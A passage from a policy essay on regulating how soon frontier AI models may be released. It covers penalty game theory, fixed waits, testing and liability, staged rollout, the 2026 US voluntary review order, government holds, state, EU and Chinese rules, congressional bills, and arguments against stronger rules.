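| A waits | 8 each | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| A releases now | A gets 7, B gets 3 | 2 each |

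If B waits, A gets 8 by waiting and 7 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by releasing. Waiting is now better in both cases, so A no longer has to guess what B will do.

Any penalty above 2 has this effect. A penalty of 1 would not stop either developer from releasing in this game. It would help in the version where a lone release is worth only 7. Without a penalty, a developer in that version waits if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will wait too. A penalty of 1 lowers that threshold to one-third.

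Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A penalty of 3 deters a developer only if that chance is above two-thirds. If the chance is 30%, the penalty has to be above 6.7. Everyone can see an early launch, so the main doubt is whether a regulator would take on a large company and win.

Slow courts weaken a penalty too. If a developer pays the penalty of 3 only after five years of appeals, and discounts future costs by 10% a year, the penalty is equivalent to about 1.9 at launch and no longer deters. Letting the regulator block the release avoids this problem because the developer never makes the early sales, but the regulator then has to know enough to act before the launch.

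### Fixed waits, tests and liability

The simplest rule is a fixed wait of, say, eight weeks between handing a finished model to testers and releasing it. Skipping tests then wouldn't let a developer launch any sooner. However, the rule doesn't change who releases first. If developer A finishes its model on 1 March and developer B on 22 March, they release on 26 April and 17 May, and A keeps its three-week lead. Developers are still under pressure to hurry during training, and might cut corners there to start the wait sooner.

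A fixed wait also gives a developer no reason to use the time well. The developer could leave the model idle for eight weeks, or put its staff to work on the next one. A regulator could pause the waiting period whenever testers lack access to the final version, but it can't easily make anyone look hard for faults. And a minor update would have to wait as long as a model that can hack into banks' computer systems.

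A test that a model must pass gives developers more reason to be careful. Suppose a developer whose model fails needs three weeks for repairs and four for a second test. Spending two extra weeks on safeguards before the first test then gets the model out sooner, on average, if it lowers the chance of failing by more than 29 percentage points. If the second test took only one week, the extra work would have to lower that chance by more than 50 points. So a rule that makes retesting very quick gives developers less reason to be careful. A bigger weakness is that developers will prepare for the test, which covers only the dangers its designers thought of.

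Liability means that a developer pays for the harm its model does. In the earlier example, eight weeks of testing cut the chance of an accident by three percentage points. The testing cost the developer $360 million and saved it only $150 million on average, because most of the $50 billion in harm from an accident would fall on other people. If those people could recover a sixth of their losses from the developer, testing would save it $375 million on average, which is more than the testing cost.

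This leaves the length of the wait to the developer, which usually knows its model better than a regulator does. But a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so the same testing would save it at most $300 million, and it would still release early no matter how much a court awarded. Many victims would also struggle to prove which model had caused their loss. For example, a person who loses money to a scam rarely knows what software the scammer used.

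In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model developers who are unsure how much harm a new algorithm will do to other people. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best result for society. If testing is cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to that result, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

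This makes sense because a test can catch the risk of a disaster too large for any company to pay for, while liability gives a developer a reason to fix faults that the test doesn't cover. But the condition that testing is cheap may not hold for frontier models, because the delay is often the largest burden of testing one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants both safety laws and liability. He argues that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

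Governments could also regulate how fast a model spreads after its first release. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly society should adopt a technology whose risks become clearer over time. In their model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. They study adoption across whole industries, which takes much longer than a deployment buffer, but the same idea supports legally required staged release.

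Suppose a rule limits a release to 1% of 100 million users for the first four weeks and 10% for the next four, before everyone gets access. A fault that takes 100 million user-days to appear would show up around day 35, when 90% of users did not yet have access. If the developer had released the model to everyone at once, the fault would have appeared after one day, with all 100 million users exposed.

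### The US government's voluntary review

In the United States, federal review before release is officially voluntary. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A developer that then runs a preview for those partners could have a buffer of well over 30 days.

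The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently fall outside the review. The order also does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release.

An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days. Companies have little reason to lobby over a wait they feel free to refuse, so they may have expected it to bind them in practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the review to impose soft mandates or win concessions from developers.

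Outsiders can't easily tell what developers have agreed to. In early August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). When someone sued for the documents, the White House cyber office withheld all 30 (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*).

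Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published cyber test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But the government could publish how long the reviews last and which models went through them, because a common buffer reassures developers only if they can see that their rivals are waiting too.

### When the government asks for a hold

The government has gone further than the order at least once. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, which were worried about cyberattacks. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during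 the preview. OpenAI released the model generally in July, so the hold lasted a few weeks.

According to two unnamed people quoted in the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), by mid-July the administration was choosing which organisations got early access to the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approval for private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate if the government chooses the early customers but leaves the public launch date to the company.

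A hold like this can protect people, but it doesn't give every developer the same buffer. If the government asks one developer to wait while its rivals sell comparable models, only that developer bears the losses from waiting. A government that picks the early customers can also favour its friends. Amodei wants any power to block a model to include safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

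Government involvement can also reduce testing. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it was sure that American systems were secure, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This might explain why Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 that month, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

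### State laws, Europe and China

American state laws on frontier AI mainly require disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws and says it is time to go beyond them. California requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day of its release, but it does not set a minimum testing time.

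The fines are also small. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, both limit the fine for a first violation to $1 million. Even if such a fine applied to releasing too early, it would be less than 0.3% of the $360 million that the developer in the earlier example would gain.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. It doesn't set a minimum wait or require approval before release. The 20 working days for outside testing come from a voluntary code of practice.

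European penalties are large enough to deter some early releases, though. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.95 billion for a company that earns $65 billion. If that fine applied to an early release worth $360 million, it would deter a developer that thought it had more than about an 18% chance of paying it. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model. If the Commission announced that it would treat very short testing as a failure to assess risk, developers would face something close to a minimum buffer without a new law.

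China comes closer to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. The length of the wait varies, and much of the review concerns political and other forbidden content. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so they do less to delay a model that a Chinese company offers only abroad or uses only internally.

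### The bills in Congress

Unlike the White House Accord, which Mascellino describes as voluntary, several proposals in Congress would bind developers. None had become law by early December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

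| Bill | What it would require before release | Who would test |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Approval for each advanced model | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Meeting safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |

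The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service says Schiff announced on 3 December, would affect release dates most directly. A developer could not sell an advanced model without approval, so it would gain nothing by skipping the examination. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers less certain because, without binding standards, they might not know what result would lead the government to block a model. They could hope that the government would not block a quick launch.

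The SAFE AI Act is closest to the combination that Guerreiro and his coauthors recommend. It would require tests and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Evaluators would examine a model before internal use and before release. The Act's outline also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

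The bill's emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. A developer that releases a model every two months would release nine in those 18 months.

Congress also has to decide whether states may go further. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws in return for a federal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.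 If one state required a longer wait than federal law, developers would probably either wait that long nationwide or launch later in that state.

Advocacy groups have asked for much of what these bills contain. When Trump signed the June order, campaigners urged Congress to make the review mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that the government, not the companies, should set the standards and that independent audits should be mandatory.

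A weak law might be worse than none. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The government can now ask for a hold, and a company that wants good relations with Washington will probably agree. If a law let the government block a model only after meeting a demanding test, a company could refuse any request for a hold that didn't meet that test.

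### Who would do the testing?

Mandatory testing needs many more qualified testers than there are now. Suppose six developers each submit six models a year, and testing each model takes one team four weeks. That is 144 weeks of work, which three teams working 48 weeks a year could just manage if submissions arrived evenly. But developers often launch within days of each other, so some models would have to queue for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were. Whichever developer was first in the queue would gain a lead.

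Demand for outside safety auditors is already rising. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. Several companies are therefore probably trying to hire from the same small group of specialists.

Amodei suggests that private organisations could do the testing, with the government authorising and inspecting them. This would add testers faster than a government agency could hire them. But the testers could become more lenient, as vehicle inspection companies in Chile did once they had to compete. If developers choose their own testers, lenient ones will attract more business. The regulator could prevent this by assigning a tester to each model and collecting the fees itself.

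A regulator that controls release dates may also be slow. Amodei, who wants AI rules modelled on those for aircraft, complains in the same essay that drug candidates typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. A law could set a deadline after which a developer may release its model unless the regulator has objected. But a firm deadline can lead to rushed decisions, as may have happened with American drug reviews. It would be safer to let the regulator extend the deadline once, if it publishes the reason.

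Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to test frontier models from across the industry, and Siegler reports that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. Such a body could give every developer the same test, so none would gain by choosing an easier one. Their buffers could still differ if developers were allowed to release models that had failed the test or had not yet been tested.

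### A wait that doesn't delay release

Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict only the use of a new model in research that aims to make AI more capable, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The wait therefore isn't a deployment buffer. Developers could still use the model for safety research, and a regulator could extend the wait.

A developer could obey this rule and still sell the model on the first day. The rule might even encourage early release, because the developer couldn't use the model for its most valuable internal work for 60 to 90 days and would have more reason to earn money from it. The buffer before release would have to come from Amodei's separate proposals to require testing and let the government stop unsafe releases.

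### Small companies and downloadable models

Amodei has written that the rules he supports fall wholly or disproportionately on frontier companies. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, disputes this and accuses Anthropic of trying to burden its smaller competitors. The bill Anthropic circulated would cover models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. It would also count all the computing that went into a model, including training after the first stage. Sacks argues that a startup that adapted someone else's large downloadable model could then face the same audits, evaluators and incident reports as a frontier developer.

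Sacks has identified a problem with that definition, but lawmakers can fix it without abandoning a common buffer. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original. The original FRONTIER Act set different duties for developers of different sizes.

A company's size is an imperfect guide to danger, though. A small company can cheaply remove the safeguards from a powerful downloadable model. A rule based on what a model can do would cover this case, but someone would first have to test the model, and small companies object to the cost of testing.

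Downloadable models need a buffer more than hosted ones, because no regulator can recall the weights after a developer publishes them. The threat of a penalty still deters developers from publishing too early, but rules could also require a period of hosted access first. For example, a developer could offer the model through its own servers for two months and repair the faults that users found before publishing the weights. This would delay an open developer's release, but the developer could sell access in the meantime.

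### The case against stronger rules

The Trump administration argues that strict rules would slow American companies and help China. In the June order, Trump attributes America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post saying that oversight of AI models would be overreach and have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". In September, when Amodei and Altman were calling for a slower pace, Trump responded "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*.

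In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer might therefore challenge, on free speech grounds, a law that required permission to publish a model. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech, and they might accept a short wait for safety testing more readily than an open-ended ban.

The administration's conduct weakens its argument against review. It has asked a company to hold back a model and has reportedly chosen who gets early access. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach. Under a published law, developers would at least know what they had to do and be able to appeal.

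Competition with China is a stronger argument against slowing research than against delaying release. During a four-week buffer, an American developer can keep improving its models, and the US government can already use the new one. The developer would lose customers to a Chinese company only if that company had a comparable model on sale. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down.

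The risk grows if the wait gets longer or the lead gets shorter. An approval process that took six months would use up most of the eight months that a Chinese developer needed to nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

National rules can restrict foreign developers to some extent. The EU's AI Act applies to any model sold in the EU, wherever its developer is based, and Congress could pass a similar law for the American market. It could also forbid American cloud companies from hosting untested models. But if a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, people can download them and run the model on their own computers. A national rule can then protect the public from a capability only until foreign developers catch up.
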